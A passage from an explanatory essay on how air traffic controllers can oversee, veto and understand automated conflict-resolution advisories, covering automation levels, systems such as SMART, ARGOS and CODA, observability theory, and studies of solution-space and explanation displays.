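Now suppose the software is right and the controller hasn't noticed the conflict between A and B. If the software has to wait for approval, the aircraft lose separation, but if it can act unless the controller vetoes it, B climbs and they stay separated. So the choice depends on whether bad advice or an inattentive controller is the bigger danger, and that will vary with the traffic and the quality of the data.

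The controller also has to veto an advisory before the pilot receives the message. After that, the controller has to issue a new clearance to an aircraft that may already be climbing. If the advisory appears at 3 minutes, a veto period longer than 18 seconds would make the climb too late.

### Where the controller stops initiating

The European ATM Master Plan, which sets out how to modernise air traffic management, sorts systems by level of automation. Valle and colleagues use its 2020 edition. At levels 1 and 2, a person initiates every action, with more support from the system at level 2. At level 3, the system initiates actions and a person monitors it. At level 2 in the TAPAS trials, people decided whether to implement the system's solution, while at level 3 the system could implement a clearance automatically.

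By this standard, the controller is the initiator up to level 2 but not from level 3 onward. An advisory that waits for the controller's approval is therefore at level 2 or lower, even though the software generated it, while a clearance that goes out unless somebody objects is at level 3 or higher.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a separate scale for AI, based on how the person and the system work together. Level 1 is assistance to humans. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes Level 2 as cooperation or collaboration under human oversight, with attention to how the person and the system share authority. Level 2B is for systems that can change strategy and reassign tasks in real time. Level 3 is for more advanced automation.

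The level numbers in the Master Plan and EASA scales don't match. Level 2 in the Master Plan means a person starts every action. EASA's Level 2 seems to allow a system to start some actions itself while a person oversees it. Anyone who describes a product as "level 2" should say which scale they mean, and ideally what happens if the controller does nothing.

A single system can also operate at several levels. It might need approval for a turn but not for a routine message, or have more autonomy at night than in the afternoon.

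### SMART and the people who can say no

The FAA's SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), which is in use, suggests reroutes around weather and congestion. Its advice goes to traffic managers rather than controllers, so it isn't quite an active advisory system in the sense used here. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* quotes Phillip Buckendorf, whose company Air Space Intelligence builds SMART, on the human operator's role: "They make the decision, they are the decider, they are the judge."

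Several people can refuse a recommendation. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's output and forward recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The command centre sends them to individual facilities, where local management decides whether to use them. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) adds that airlines can then accept or decline them. The newspaper reports that local controllers make the decision at the facility, whereas AVweb reports that management does, and this difference matters for establishing who is responsible.

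They do sometimes refuse. Delta told the newspaper that Atlanta-area facilities had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations.

Rejecting a reroute also does little harm. If a traffic manager rejects one, the flight keeps its existing plan, and the loss is typically time and fuel. The FAA's figures put the average saving at 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons per rerouted flight. No one has to prevent a loss of separation within 18 seconds. The claim that the human decides is therefore fairly believable for SMART, though in a long chain of reviewers, each may assume that somebody else has checked the details.

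(The FAA says that SMART can "identify potential conflicts before they occur". This presumably means too many flights wanting the same airspace or runway, since the agency also says that SMART plays no part in keeping aircraft apart.)

The rollout has moved faster than planned. The FAA launched SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026, extended it to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October, and announced on 10 November that it would go to all 22 en-route centres. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports a letter in which 24 House Democrats pointed out that the announcement came on day 50 of a planned 90-day validation period. At a hearing on 1 December, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said that the agency was still validating the tool with airlines and that the tool ran separately from controllers' systems. A congressman asked which benchmarks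 had shown that SMART was ready to expand, and Bedford didn't name any.

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had not been involved in SMART's "design, testing, or implementation" and so couldn't speak to its effect on the workforce, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. Even if controllers aren't the tool's users, they have to handle the rerouted aircraft and would be the first to notice if it moved a queue from one sector to another.

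### Dividing the traffic

ARGOS is aimed much more directly at the controller's job. Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre handles high-altitude traffic over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and part of Germany. According to Hendrickx, ARGOS is meant to support the controller's decisions in complex traffic and to take over separation completely in basic traffic.

Hendrickx's slides give an unusual reason for going straight to full automation in the easy cases. A centre that automates a little more of every task each year will inevitably pass through a stage where software makes most of the decisions and people monitor it, with too little thought given to what those people need. Maastricht wants to skip that stage by automating fully in a small, constrained environment and then expanding that environment.

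A thunderstorm or a pilot's request can turn a routine flight into a complicated one, which then has to go back to a controller. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* gives night traffic as an example of when the system might execute its own solutions, which suggests quiet conditions in which a controller could take a flight back without much trouble.

ARGOS also builds some margin into its targets by requiring more separation the further ahead it predicts, from 5 nautical miles now to 6 miles one minute ahead and 8 miles eight minutes ahead. If the requirement rises steadily between those points, it would be about 7.1 miles for A and B. The immediate 10-degree turn gives 7.2 miles, which only just meets the requirement.

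According to the slides, liability would also shift from operators to organisations and producers, and its basis would shift from negligence to product defects. This fits basic traffic, where no controller chooses the clearance. It fits less well when a controller accepts the software's advice, because the manufacturer can argue that the controller is responsible.

DIRC, the digital controller built by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), takes on certain tasks independently and coordinates with the human controller about which ones (DLR, *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit*, 2026).

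*Importance of Delegation and Redelegation in Human-Autonomy-Teamed Air Traffic Control* (Hunger and Theis, 2025) distinguishes four ways to transfer aircraft between a human controller and a digital controller from the same DLR project. The human can give the digital controller an aircraft or take one back. The digital controller can ask for an aircraft, which needs the human's agreement, or hand one back.

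Researchers showed the idea to seven controllers in five-minute scenarios. These tested the buttons and symbols, as the digital controller didn't work and the researchers had assigned the aircraft in advance. The controllers liked the idea, and all seven said they needed no extra information before taking an aircraft back. Six would hand over routine tasks, or an aircraft whose conflict they had already resolved and that was only passing through. Only one would hand over work when overloaded. This is awkward for a system meant to relieve busy controllers, but it makes some sense, because choosing what to delegate adds to their work.

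Transfers that the software starts are the most worrying. All seven controllers expected it to return an aircraft if it had difficulty solving a conflict, but some of them noticed a hand-back only after looking closely at the display. In the example of A and B, if the software hands B back at 3 minutes, the controller has the same 18 seconds as before to order the climb, but no advice. The controller may also spend several of those seconds not knowing that B is theirs, so a hand-back needs a much earlier deadline than an advisory.

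Another question is who has to move when an aircraft under human control conflicts with one under software control. Five of the seven wanted the software to hand its aircraft over to the controller in that case. This makes it clear who resolves the conflict, but gives the controller more work each time.

### CODA's rules for delegating a task

CODA, a European research project, avoids much of this by keeping its assistant away from separation altogether. The prototype helps en-route controllers with smaller jobs, such as changing a transponder code or preparing a handover to the next sector. Veyrié and colleagues give five conditions that a task must meet before the assistant can have it:

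- It doesn't create, change or replace a clearance related to separation or otherwise critical to safety.
- It has no direct and immediate effect on separation.
- Its duration and consequences are limited.
- The controller can see it, interrupt it, reverse it and recover from it.
- Nothing about the traffic, coordination or communications makes the delegation ambiguous.

Whether an instruction can be delegated depends more on its purpose than on its name. The controller may be able to delegate a speed change meant to smooth the flow of traffic, but not the same change when it is meant to keep two aircraft apart. The assistant can't take over anything for a flight in a detected or suspected conflict, so it would leave both A and B to the controller.

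CODA has three modes. In Manual, the assistant monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it recommends taking a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it takes the task and notifies the controller, who has a short time to veto this. Taking a task moves it to the assistant's side of the screen but doesn't let the assistant issue separation clearances or talk freely to pilots.

The mode depends on traffic, task load and an estimate of the controller's mental state, which may come from physiological sensors. The software rates each as low, medium or high (1, 2 or 3), both now and in the near future, and combines the two ratings:

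score = (weight for now × current rating) + (weight for later × predicted rating)

The two weights add up to 1. With illustrative weights of 0.6 and 0.4, medium traffic that is about to become heavy scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. The assistant becomes more active only after the highest of the three scores has stayed above a threshold for a set time. The threshold for becoming less active again is different, so small changes in traffic don't switch the mode back and forth.

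Proactive-Strong also requires a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state. If the estimate is missing or doubtful, the assistant can't go beyond Proactive-Light. This limit is mostly cautious for a system that acts on its own, but refusing to act is safe only if somebody has time to do the work instead. The published rules also return Proactive-Light to Manual when the estimate becomes unreliable, so a loose sensor could take away help during a busy period and leave the controller with many small tasks.

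CODA's rules are much more explicit than anything published for SMART, so they are easier to criticise. They are still a design, which controllers have reviewed in workshops, and Veyrié and colleagues don't claim that it reduces workload or improves performance.

### When refusal costs too much

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have the control to act. They also list time and resources among the conditions for effective oversight. Without these, a person can end up responsible for preventing harm but unable to do it, and the organisation has only an illusion of human control.

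A controller with 18 seconds to decide can legally refuse a clearance but can do little else. In TAPAS, which gives some idea of how people behave under that kind of pressure, controllers who disagreed with a clearance still tended to accept it if it solved the conflict. That may have been sensible, since a slightly clumsy solution that works is better than a long search for a nicer one. But it means that clicking "accept" doesn't show that the controller agreed with the clearance or would have noticed if it didn't solve the conflict.

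Accepting advice takes one action, while refusing it means finding another remedy, checking it and possibly explaining it to the next sector. A controller with six other aircraft calling will often accept because it takes less work. These busy periods are also when the advice is most likely to be wrong because a clearance has not been entered into the system.

Controllers in the TAPAS trials also worried about losing their skills if they only monitored. The researchers made the level 3 system malfunction in some runs, and the controllers detected the failure and took over every time. Valle and colleagues attribute this to the controllers being well trained. The result is encouraging, but these controllers had spent their careers resolving conflicts by hand, and the test can't show how well someone would perform after five years of watching software resolve them.

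Whether anyone can refuse the system as a whole depends on staffing. Hunger and Theis call staffing the primary factor in Europe's air traffic flow management delays in 2023, and the FAA is thousands of certified controllers short, so tools that let fewer people handle more aircraft are attractive. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* presents DIRC as a way to let one controller run a sector, and reports that traffic of up to 125 percent of a sector's declared capacity was handled safely in trials.

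Suppose a sector with two controllers has a limit of 40 aircraft an hour. At 125 percent of that limit, it would take 50. The controller can still take back any single flight from the software, and so formally remains in charge of each one. But if the software starts giving bad advice and the controller wants to switch it off, the sector has 10 more aircraft an hour than the old limit allowed, and perhaps one person instead of two to handle all the traffic.

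The centre could keep the limit at what its staff can manage without the software. Controllers could then still refuse the software's advice, but the centre would lose most of the extra capacity and much of its reason for buying the system. Alternatively, it could accept the extra flights and stop new ones from entering as soon as the software fails. That would take ten or fifteen minutes to help, and until then someone would still have to keep the aircraft already in the sector apart.

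## What observability requires of an advisory system

A controller needs some sign that something is wrong before refusing an advisory or switching off the software behind it. The right to refuse is of little use if the screen looks the same whether the advice is good or bad. Control engineers and human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, both call the property that such a screen lacks observability, but they mean slightly different things by it.

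### Kálmán's version

Rudolf Kálmán introduced the term "observability" in control theory around 1960. In his sense, a system is observable if someone who sees only its outputs over a period of time can work out its complete internal state.

The wind acting on aircraft A is a simple example. A's progress along its track depends on its position p, airspeed s and tailwind w (negative for a headwind). Suppose the only output is the radar position. A few sweeps are enough to calculate that A's ground speed is 480 knots. But A could be flying at 480 knots in still air or at 500 knots into a 20-knot headwind, and if the airspeed and wind stay constant, more radar data won't distinguish between the two.

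Kálmán's test gives the same answer. Write the state as x, its rate of change as Fx and the output as Hx, where F and H are tables of fixed numbers. Then stack up H, HF, HF² and so on, one row for each number in the state. The system is observable only if all those rows are independent. With x = (p, s, w), they are:

H = (1, 0, 0)

HF = (0, 1, 1)

HF² = (0, 0, 0)

That makes two useful rows for three unknowns. The second row gives the ground speed, s + w, but neither row separates the airspeed s from the wind w. If A also transmits its airspeed, as many airliners do, this adds the row (0, 1, 0), and subtracting the airspeed from the ground speed gives the wind.

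As long as aircraft A flies straight, it hardly matters how much of its ground speed comes from airspeed and how much from wind. If A turns, the wind pushes it from a different angle, and two combinations of airspeed and wind that gave the same ground speed before the turn now produce different paths. So a quantity that can't be observed can be harmless until someone issues a clearance that depends on it.

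### The version for people

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) use "observability" to mean that users should be able to see what automation is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process it works on. "Climb B to 31,000 feet" doesn't meet this standard on its own, because it leaves out A, the reason for the climb, and C, which may be in the way. They pair observability with directability, the ability to redirect the machine easily. They also argue that people are too quick to blame human error when an automated system fails, since many of these systems work only because their users make up for machines that show them very little.

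*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), written for robot designers, divides the idea into three parts. Observability means letting others see the relevant parts of one's status and of one's knowledge of the task and surroundings. Predictability means acting regularly enough that others can rely on it in their own plans. Directability covers commands, suggestions and warnings. For B's climb, the controller needs to see that the software has taken C into account, to trust that it won't change its advice to a left turn during the radio call, and to be able to refuse the advice.

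Here observability covers what the system will do next, as it does for Christoffersen and Woods. Johnson and colleagues would call that predictability. The difference is mostly in the label, but it can confuse anyone who compares two sets of requirements.

The definition of observability also applies to what the software can observe of the controller's decisions. If a controller turns aircraft A but doesn't enter the turn in the computer, the software can't observe the clearance.

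As in Kálmán's theory, if two internal states of an advisory system produce the same outputs, nobody can tell them apart by watching, however skilled they are. Most of the rest of the theory needs changing. Kálmán's observer knows the system's equations and watches its outputs continuously, while a controller has a rough idea of how the software works and is also watching a dozen other aircraft. The mathematics allows the answer to take ten minutes, but a controller may need it sooner. A controller also has no use for the complete internal state, which for a neural network would be thousands of numbers.

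Control theorists who work on air traffic have made some of these changes. *Critical Observability and Hybrid Observers for Error Detection in Air Traffic Management*, by Di Benedetto, Di Gennaro and D'Innocenzo, uses the example of crossing a runway, where a person's mistaken picture of the situation can end in a catastrophe. The observer only has to recognise the dangerous states, but must do so immediately. *Distributed Control and Stochastic Analysis of Hybrid Systems* describes a case with five agents, four of them people, and requires detection within a single step of the model. In these examples a computer watches for people's mistakes, whereas a controller using an advisory system has to watch for the computer's. Still, the controller also needs a display that shows fewer states, but shows them quickly.

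### Old wind, same display

Suppose an advisory system gets a new wind forecast every three hours. The feed stops overnight, and by morning the software is using a forecast that is nine hours old. Aircraft A and B are on their usual crossing tracks. The software advises turning B left 10 degrees and shows a predicted distance of 7.2 miles between them.

If the wind hasn't changed, the advice is fine. If the radio call and the pilot's response take 30 seconds, B passes 6.7 miles behind A.

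Now suppose the jet stream has moved, and A is about to meet a headwind 40 knots stronger than the one in the old file. (For simplicity, the whole change comes at once and B's wind stays the same.) The screen still shows a 10-degree turn and a separation of 7.2 miles. A reaches the crossing late, and B passes 4.6 miles behind it, which is less than the 5-mile minimum.

To avoid this, the controller would only have needed to know that the file was old, which would have been reason enough to leave more room. A 15-degree turn gives 7.1 miles even in the new wind. A climb would have been better still, provided C isn't there, because it hardly depends on the wind.

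The problem shows up on radar, but slowly. Suppose the software restarts each prediction from A's real position but still assumes a speed of 480 knots. The predicted distance is 6.5 miles after 30 seconds, 6.1 miles a minute later, and 5.7 miles a minute after that. Someone watching only that number would realise that the prediction was wrong, but not whether the wind or A's airspeed was the cause. The predicted distance drops below 5 miles about 48 seconds before the aircraft lose separation. The radio call and the pilot's response take 30 seconds, so the controller has at most 18 seconds to decide what to do.

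The old wind data also makes the deadlines wrong. With the nine-hour-old file, the software calculates that the controller can wait up to 2.7 minutes to decide on the 15-degree turn. In the real wind, the limit is about 1.3 minutes. A countdown on the advisory would be useful in normal operation, but here it would encourage the controller to wait too long.

### The condition that the display breaks

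In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann worked out a way to find this kind of fault on paper, with an aircraft autopilot as their main case. The analyst first models the machine as a list of states and the events that move it from one to another, and groups the states by what the user has to tell apart to do the job. A second model describes what the user sees on the display and has learned from the manual. The analyst runs the two models side by side through every possible sequence of events, looking for a point where the user would believe the machine is in one group when it is in another.

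For any two states s₁ and s₂, the condition is roughly:

if k(s₁) ≠ k(s₂), then d(s₁) ≠ d(s₂)

Here k is the group and d is what the user has seen. The system belongs in the group "use the advice as it stands" when its wind data are fresh, and in "leave more room or climb" when they are old. The interface fails because its displays are the same for both groups.

What the user has seen includes earlier messages, but a controller who starts a later shift may not have seen them. Suppose "wind feed lost" appeared at two in the morning and the night controller dismissed it. That controller can still tell the two states apart from memory, but the colleague who takes over at six cannot. An analysis that assumes one user for the whole night would miss this problem and pass the interface.

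The same comparison can catch actions with effects the user hasn't been told about. For example, a controller may think an "accept" button only updates the plan, when it also transmits the clearance by data link.

The method has two weaknesses for advisory systems. It can only compare states in the model, so it will miss a problem with outdated wind data if the analyst didn't think to include it. And any difference in the display satisfies the formula, even grey text in a corner that nobody reads. Bolton and Bass (2010), in *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, partly address this by modelling the person's mission, the person's task behaviour and the operating environment separately, alongside the interface and the automation. But the combined model can become very large. Five models with only ten states each have 100,000 combinations, and a sector full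 of moving aircraft has far more than ten states. Formal checking therefore suits the modes and data feeds of an advisory system better than its traffic.

### Words that sound like observability

The old wind file also helps to separate observability from several terms that people use almost interchangeably.

**Transparency** is how much a display shows of the system's inputs, reasoning and limits. Putting the age of the wind file on a status page three clicks away makes the system more transparent but doesn't help a controller working A and B. Observability can also improve with very little transparency. If the software stops advising turns when its wind data is more than six hours old, and controllers know this from training, they can tell the two states apart without seeing the data.

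**An explanation** is an account of why the system advised an action, in terms the recipient can use. "Turn B left 10 degrees to pass 7.2 miles behind A" is clear and matches the system's calculation, but the distance is wrong. An explanation based on the same data as the advice will repeat any error in that data, and a fluent one might make the controller more confident in a bad turn.

**Interpretability** has at least two meanings. In machine learning, it usually means how well a person can follow a model's steps from input to output. Hawk, the Project Bluebird agent with written rules, does well by that standard, and the learning agent with neural networks does badly. Procter and colleagues instead divide transparency into explainability, which is about how an agent makes a decision, and interpretability, which is about why. They judge interpretability by whether controllers can make sense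 of the agent's clearances. Although Hawk's rules are easy to read, its clearances didn't always make sense to controllers, who were baffled that it kept one flight, AKK8, on a heading when the flight could have resumed its own navigation.

**Traceability** means that someone can reconstruct the decision afterwards. If the system logs the age of every input, an investigator can establish the next day that the wind data was nine hours old when the controller accepted the turn. This can help prevent another incident, but the log can be complete even if the controller had no way to notice that the data was old.

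### Seven things to test

IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2024), from the international federation of controllers' associations, defines observability as feedback that gives insight into a process. Its list, taken from the researchers David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, includes putting details in context, showing how things develop over time, showing future activities, and breaking down a conclusion into its sources and evidence.

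These are sensible aims. The second would have helped with the old wind, because 5.7 miles looks safe by itself but 6.5, 6.1, 5.7 in successive minutes doesn't. But a manufacturer could say that almost any display "provides context". A requirement is more useful if a system can fail it, which means naming the person who has to perceive something and the time by which they have to do it. The following list is an illustration and doesn't come from any regulation:

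| What must be observable | Who must perceive it, and by when | The system fails the test if |
|---|---|---|
| The problem addressed | Tactical controller, before judging the action | The controller can't say which conflict "climb B" is meant to solve |
| The data used and their age | Both controllers, while there is still time to choose something else | Controllers accept the same turns with a frozen wind feed as with a fresh one |
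| The operating mode | Both controllers, as soon as it changes, and anyone who takes over the sector | After a switch from approval to veto, a controller thinks that doing nothing will stop the climb |
| The proposed action | Tactical controller, before speaking to the pilot | The controller names the wrong aircraft or level, or can't say whether the climb is still pending |
| The constraints considered | Tactical controller for traffic and planning controller for agreements with other sectors, before accepting | C is on the radar screen but missing from the software's data, and the controller accepts the climb |
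| Confidence or limits | Tactical controller, before the last good alternative expires | Controllers treat a turn with 0.2 miles to spare like one with four |
| The next step | Tactical controller, before moving on to another aircraft | The controller doesn't expect to give B a second clearance to rejoin its route |

Timing matters as much as content. For the wind file, "while there is still time" means before 1.3 minutes if the controller is to use the 15-degree turn. If the controller notices the warning only at 2 minutes, they have perceived the right thing too late, and the system should fail the test. An interview after the exercise could easily miss this, because the controller would truthfully say that they had seen the warning.

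For the same reason, it is better to test what controllers do than what they say. Asking "how old is the wind data?" during an exercise prompts them to look for the answer. Evaluators can avoid prompting them by freezing the feed without announcement and comparing their clearances with those from normal runs. The normal runs are needed because a display that makes controllers distrust everything would get a perfect score on the faults alone, even though controllers would also reject good advice.

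The number of runs matters too. If controllers catch the old wind in all ten runs, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 5 percent takes about 60 runs without a miss. Both figures assume that the runs are independent, and they won't be if the same controllers do them all and start to expect a trick.

Mode changes are easy to overlook when they reduce what the software does. If CODA's assistant drops from Proactive-Strong to Proactive-Light, a controller who misses the change will think the assistant is doing tasks that it is only offering to do. Those tasks then don't get done, even though the software is working correctly.

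Confidence is probably the hardest item to specify. If the screen shows "90 percent" beside a turn, that might mean the chance that A and B stay 5 miles apart or, with a learning agent, the probability that the network picks that turn. Either figure could stay high when the wind data is out of date, because the software would calculate it from the same old file. The system could instead show a plain limit, such as "needs B to climb at 1,000 feet per minute", which a controller who knows that B is heavy can use straight away.

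### The case for showing less

The seven requirements could add seven items to an already crowded screen. If each takes two seconds to read, a controller with 18 seconds to decide would spend 14 of them reading.

The WIZARD project, which involved NATS and the University of York, interviewed controllers and had people try prototypes in which a hidden person acted as the software. According to the University of York's *Considering human/machine interaction*, controllers want to understand how a tool makes its decisions, but too much information at the wrong time could distract them and make the work less safe. In some situations, they may not need to know about the tool's actions at all.

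Other research also supports limiting what a system shows. The controllers who watched Falcon, the agent that displays complete plans, liked having the plans but told Procter and colleagues that "it is a lot to interpret". Johnson and colleagues ask designers to provide enough observability to support the work that people and machines do together, and warn against trying to maximise it. Johnson and Vera (2019) consider knowing what to share part of good teamwork.

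The objection is right about the quantity of information, but it doesn't show that a designer can safely leave out the age of the wind data. The York guidance gives no figures for how much information is too much, and its exception covers information that controllers don't need to maintain their picture of the traffic. According to the same guidance, controllers must be confident that the tool will operate safely if they are to concentrate on their own tasks. Knowing that the wind file was old would undermine that confidence.

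Degani and Heymann's condition helps to decide what a display can leave out, because it requires different displays only for states that call for different actions. If two radars give equally good positions for A, the controller doesn't need to know which one supplied the position. The controller also doesn't need a message each time CODA's assistant successfully changes a transponder code.

The same rule can apply to single advisories. The 10-degree turn fails if A's headwind is more than about 32 knots stronger than forecast, while the climb works in almost any wind. The software could therefore show "wind 9 hours old" beside the turn but not the climb, so the controller would see the forecast's age only when it might change the decision.

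Showing problems only when they arise also has a weakness. If the program that checks the age of the wind forecast crashes, no warning appears and the screen looks the same as it does when all is well. A small permanent label showing the time of the last wind forecast would avoid this because it doesn't need a checking program, but a controller would have to notice during a busy morning that the time hadn't changed since the night shift.

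## Displays and explanations that show why an action is advised

A label with the time of the last wind forecast helps a controller decide how much room to leave, but it doesn't show why the software advises a left turn for B. A right turn, a climb or a lower speed might work just as well, and a controller who already had one of these in mind will want to know what is wrong with it.

Some displays draw every safe and unsafe option, so that the controller can see where the advised action falls among them. Others rank a few alternatives, colour the radar map or give a reason in words.

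### A ring of headings and speeds

Ecological interface design displays the limits set by physics and procedures and leaves the choice to the user. Its best-known result for air traffic is the solution-space diagram. When the controller selects an aircraft, a ring appears around it. Each point in the ring represents a heading, given by its direction from the centre, and a speed, given by its distance from the centre. The inner and outer edges mark the slowest and fastest the aircraft can fly, and coloured triangles cover the combinations of heading and speed that would cause a conflict.

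The triangles come from relative velocity. For aircraft B, flying north at 480 knots, the software builds A's triangle like this:

1. It finds the direction from B to A. A is 58.7 miles away, 42.9 degrees to the left of north.
2. It imagines a circle with a 5-mile radius around A and draws two lines from B that just touch it. Each line is 4.9 degrees from the direction of A, because sin 4.9° = 5/58.7. If B's velocity relative to A points between the lines, B will enter the circle.
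3. It shifts this wedge by A's own velocity, 480 knots east. B's velocity relative to A is B's velocity minus A's, so adding A's velocity back gives the headings and speeds that B itself must avoid.

*Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) calls the shifted wedge a velocity obstacle, a term from robotics.

At 480 knots, the wedge covers every heading from 5.6 degrees left of north to 13.9 degrees right. The controller can see that B's present heading is inside the wedge and that the advised 10-degree left turn would take it outside. The controller can also see that B could turn right by 14 degrees or more and pass in front of A, or keep its heading and slow to below 435 knots, if it can fly that slowly at 30,000 feet.

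The ring covers only one level, so it doesn't show whether a climb would work. To see that, the controller would need a second ring for 31,000 feet, where C is ten miles ahead of B. Because C is so close, the lines of its triangle would be 30 degrees either side of it, compared with 4.9 for A, and the triangle would look much more alarming. But B would take ten minutes to come within 5 miles of C, and less than five minutes to come that close to A. Designers can limit the triangles to conflicts within a set time, though too short a limit would hide the conflict with C.

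*Solution Space Path Planning* (Zou, Lyu and Borst, 2026) compares the diagram with two similar displays. The Highly Interactive Problem Solver marks the stretches of an aircraft's track where it would be in conflict. The Travel Space Representation marks where on the map the controller could add one waypoint to take the aircraft around the conflict and back to its route. Allowing only one waypoint keeps the picture simple, but the detour may be inefficient when several aircraft are in the way.

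Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre introduced a display of this kind, the Lateral Obstacle & Resolution Display (LORD), for live traffic in 2024. TU Delft, where the underlying research took place, says controllers can adapt it to their preferences. LORD leaves the choice of action to the controller, so it isn't an active advisory system in the sense used here.

When a system recommends an action, the ring shows whether the advice is safe but not why the software preferred it, since a left turn and a lower speed can both be outside the triangles. The Delft thesis *Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control* therefore also displayed the constraints that guided a path-planning program. Zou and colleagues instead designed a program that searches the same space the controller sees. It found paths in 3.69 milliseconds on average in a Dutch sector, fast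 enough for a controller to try out ideas, but they haven't tested whether controllers understand its choices any better.

### A gap in the wrong place

Wrong data can make an unsafe option look safe on the ring. Suppose A's broadcast position lags 7.5 miles behind its real one, an error reported in field studies. The software draws A's triangle from the broadcast position, while the radar symbol stays in the right place.

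| Instruction to B | Predicted distance from A | Real distance from A |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 3.2 miles | 2.1 miles |
| Turn left 10 degrees | 2.4 miles | 7.2 miles |
| Turn right 5 degrees | 6.0 miles | 0.4 miles |
| Turn right 10 degrees | 8.7 miles | 3.0 miles |

The software would now reject the good turn and might advise the 5-degree right turn, which takes B almost straight into A. The controller's only clue on the screen is that the triangle no longer points quite towards A's radar symbol, a mismatch of 4.9 degrees. Beyond about 50 miles, an error of this kind is practically invisible.

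Researchers at Delft University of Technology used this fault to test whether people could recognize bad advice. Their 16 participants were students and staff who knew the diagram well, but none had worked as a controller. Each watched a simulation of a sector with about 11 aircraft, run at three times normal speed. Advice appeared four times per run and took effect after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected it. In the faulty runs, one aircraft's reported position lagged by 7.5 miles, and three of the four advisories were wrong.

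All participants had the diagram, and half could also click a triangle to highlight the aircraft that caused it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle. Each person worked a simple sector and a complex one, with and without the fault. The researchers recorded acceptances, rejections, response times and how often people opened the diagrams. They also collected ratings of agreement and workload, and asked participants to think aloud. A diagnosis counted only if the participant identified the aircraft and explained what was wrong with its position.

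In the complex sector, people with the extra links diagnosed the fault more often (p = 0.046, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 20 if the links did nothing). This is weak evidence because each group had only eight people and the study used so many measures. The group with links also rejected more of the wrong advice, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People in both groups often accepted wrong advice, and one participant in each group never rejected any.

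Both groups accepted most of the correct advice, with no significant difference between them. But in the simple sector, the people with links gave lower agreement ratings whether or not there was a fault, so the extra information may have made them more critical of correct advice too. The study didn't test the diagram's own effect, because everyone had the diagram.

Acceptance was a poor measure. The simulator let participants steer an aircraft only after it had received advice, and ten of the 16 mainly wanted control. They often clicked "accept", the upper of the two buttons, and then steered the aircraft their own way. Some participants noticed the fault but thought it made the advice inefficient rather than unsafe, so they accepted the advice and tried to improve it.

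I think the most useful finding is controllers' urge to take over from the software. When a display shows five safe options next to the recommended one, each gives the controller a reason to disagree. This helps if the recommendation is wrong, but if it's right, the controller may use time and radio calls on a different solution that is no better.

Vaiopoulos's (2023) master's thesis, *Interface design for human-automation collaboration in highly automated ATC environments*, tested a more elaborate display of this kind with 15 active controllers from Maastricht. The concept interface added visual explanations and interactive elements to the radar picture, and the controllers could understand the automation's plans and the reasoning behind them. But the traffic in these scenarios didn't move, so the controllers didn't have to understand a plan before it went out of date. Their ratings of the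 interface also correlated with their attitudes to new technology in general, so a test that recruited only enthusiasts would probably produce overly favourable ratings.

### Heat maps and storyboards

ARTIMATION, a European research project, compared three ways of showing a solution from a genetic algorithm, a type of evolutionary search similar to Falcon's. The algorithm scores sets of flight paths by how long any conflicts last, how long the paths are and how many instructions they need.

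The "black box" display showed the proposed paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heat map added green areas where the program had found good paths and red areas where it had found conflicts, so a controller could see how long each turn could wait. The storyboard showed the solution step by step. It could also include a less efficient alternative and a "limit solution", which is what the controller would have to do after waiting.

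The heat map comes from paths that the program explored, but it can mislead. The program evaluates whole sets of paths, whereas the map adds up the results for each aircraft separately. Either turning A right 20 degrees or turning B left 10 degrees resolves the conflict between them, so the map could show both paths in green. A controller who used both would bring the aircraft within 3.0 miles of each other.

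In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024), Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested the displays with 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to leave the training centre. (The abstract gives 10 experts and 11 students.) Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they would use and filled in questionnaires.

Participants understood the black box, the simplest display, significantly better than the storyboard and found it more acceptable than either of the other displays. Trust didn't differ significantly between displays. In the debriefings, all 11 experts and six of the students preferred the black box, while three students chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. Experts said the black box let them decide faster. They worried that the heat map would hide information on the radar screen and that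 the storyboard would take up too much of their attention.

In recordings of brain activity, by contrast, experts seemed to respond most favourably to the storyboard and students to the heat map, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The paper also gives average scores for the statement "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated". In easy scenarios, the black box and the heat map both scored 4.33 out of 5 and the storyboard 4.22. In hard scenarios, all three scored 3.44. So the two displays designed to explain the solution added nothing to people's sense of understanding it. (These averages are all exact ninths, so they probably come from nine people rather than 21. The project had run an earlier test with nine controllers, which Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022) describe in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*.)

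This black box showed every instruction, the turning points and the smallest distance between the aircraft, which is most of what a controller needs to check a solution. The result therefore doesn't establish that controllers don't want explanations. ARTIMATION didn't test a real black box, which would have shown only "turn left 10 degrees", or whether any of the displays helped people catch a wrong solution.

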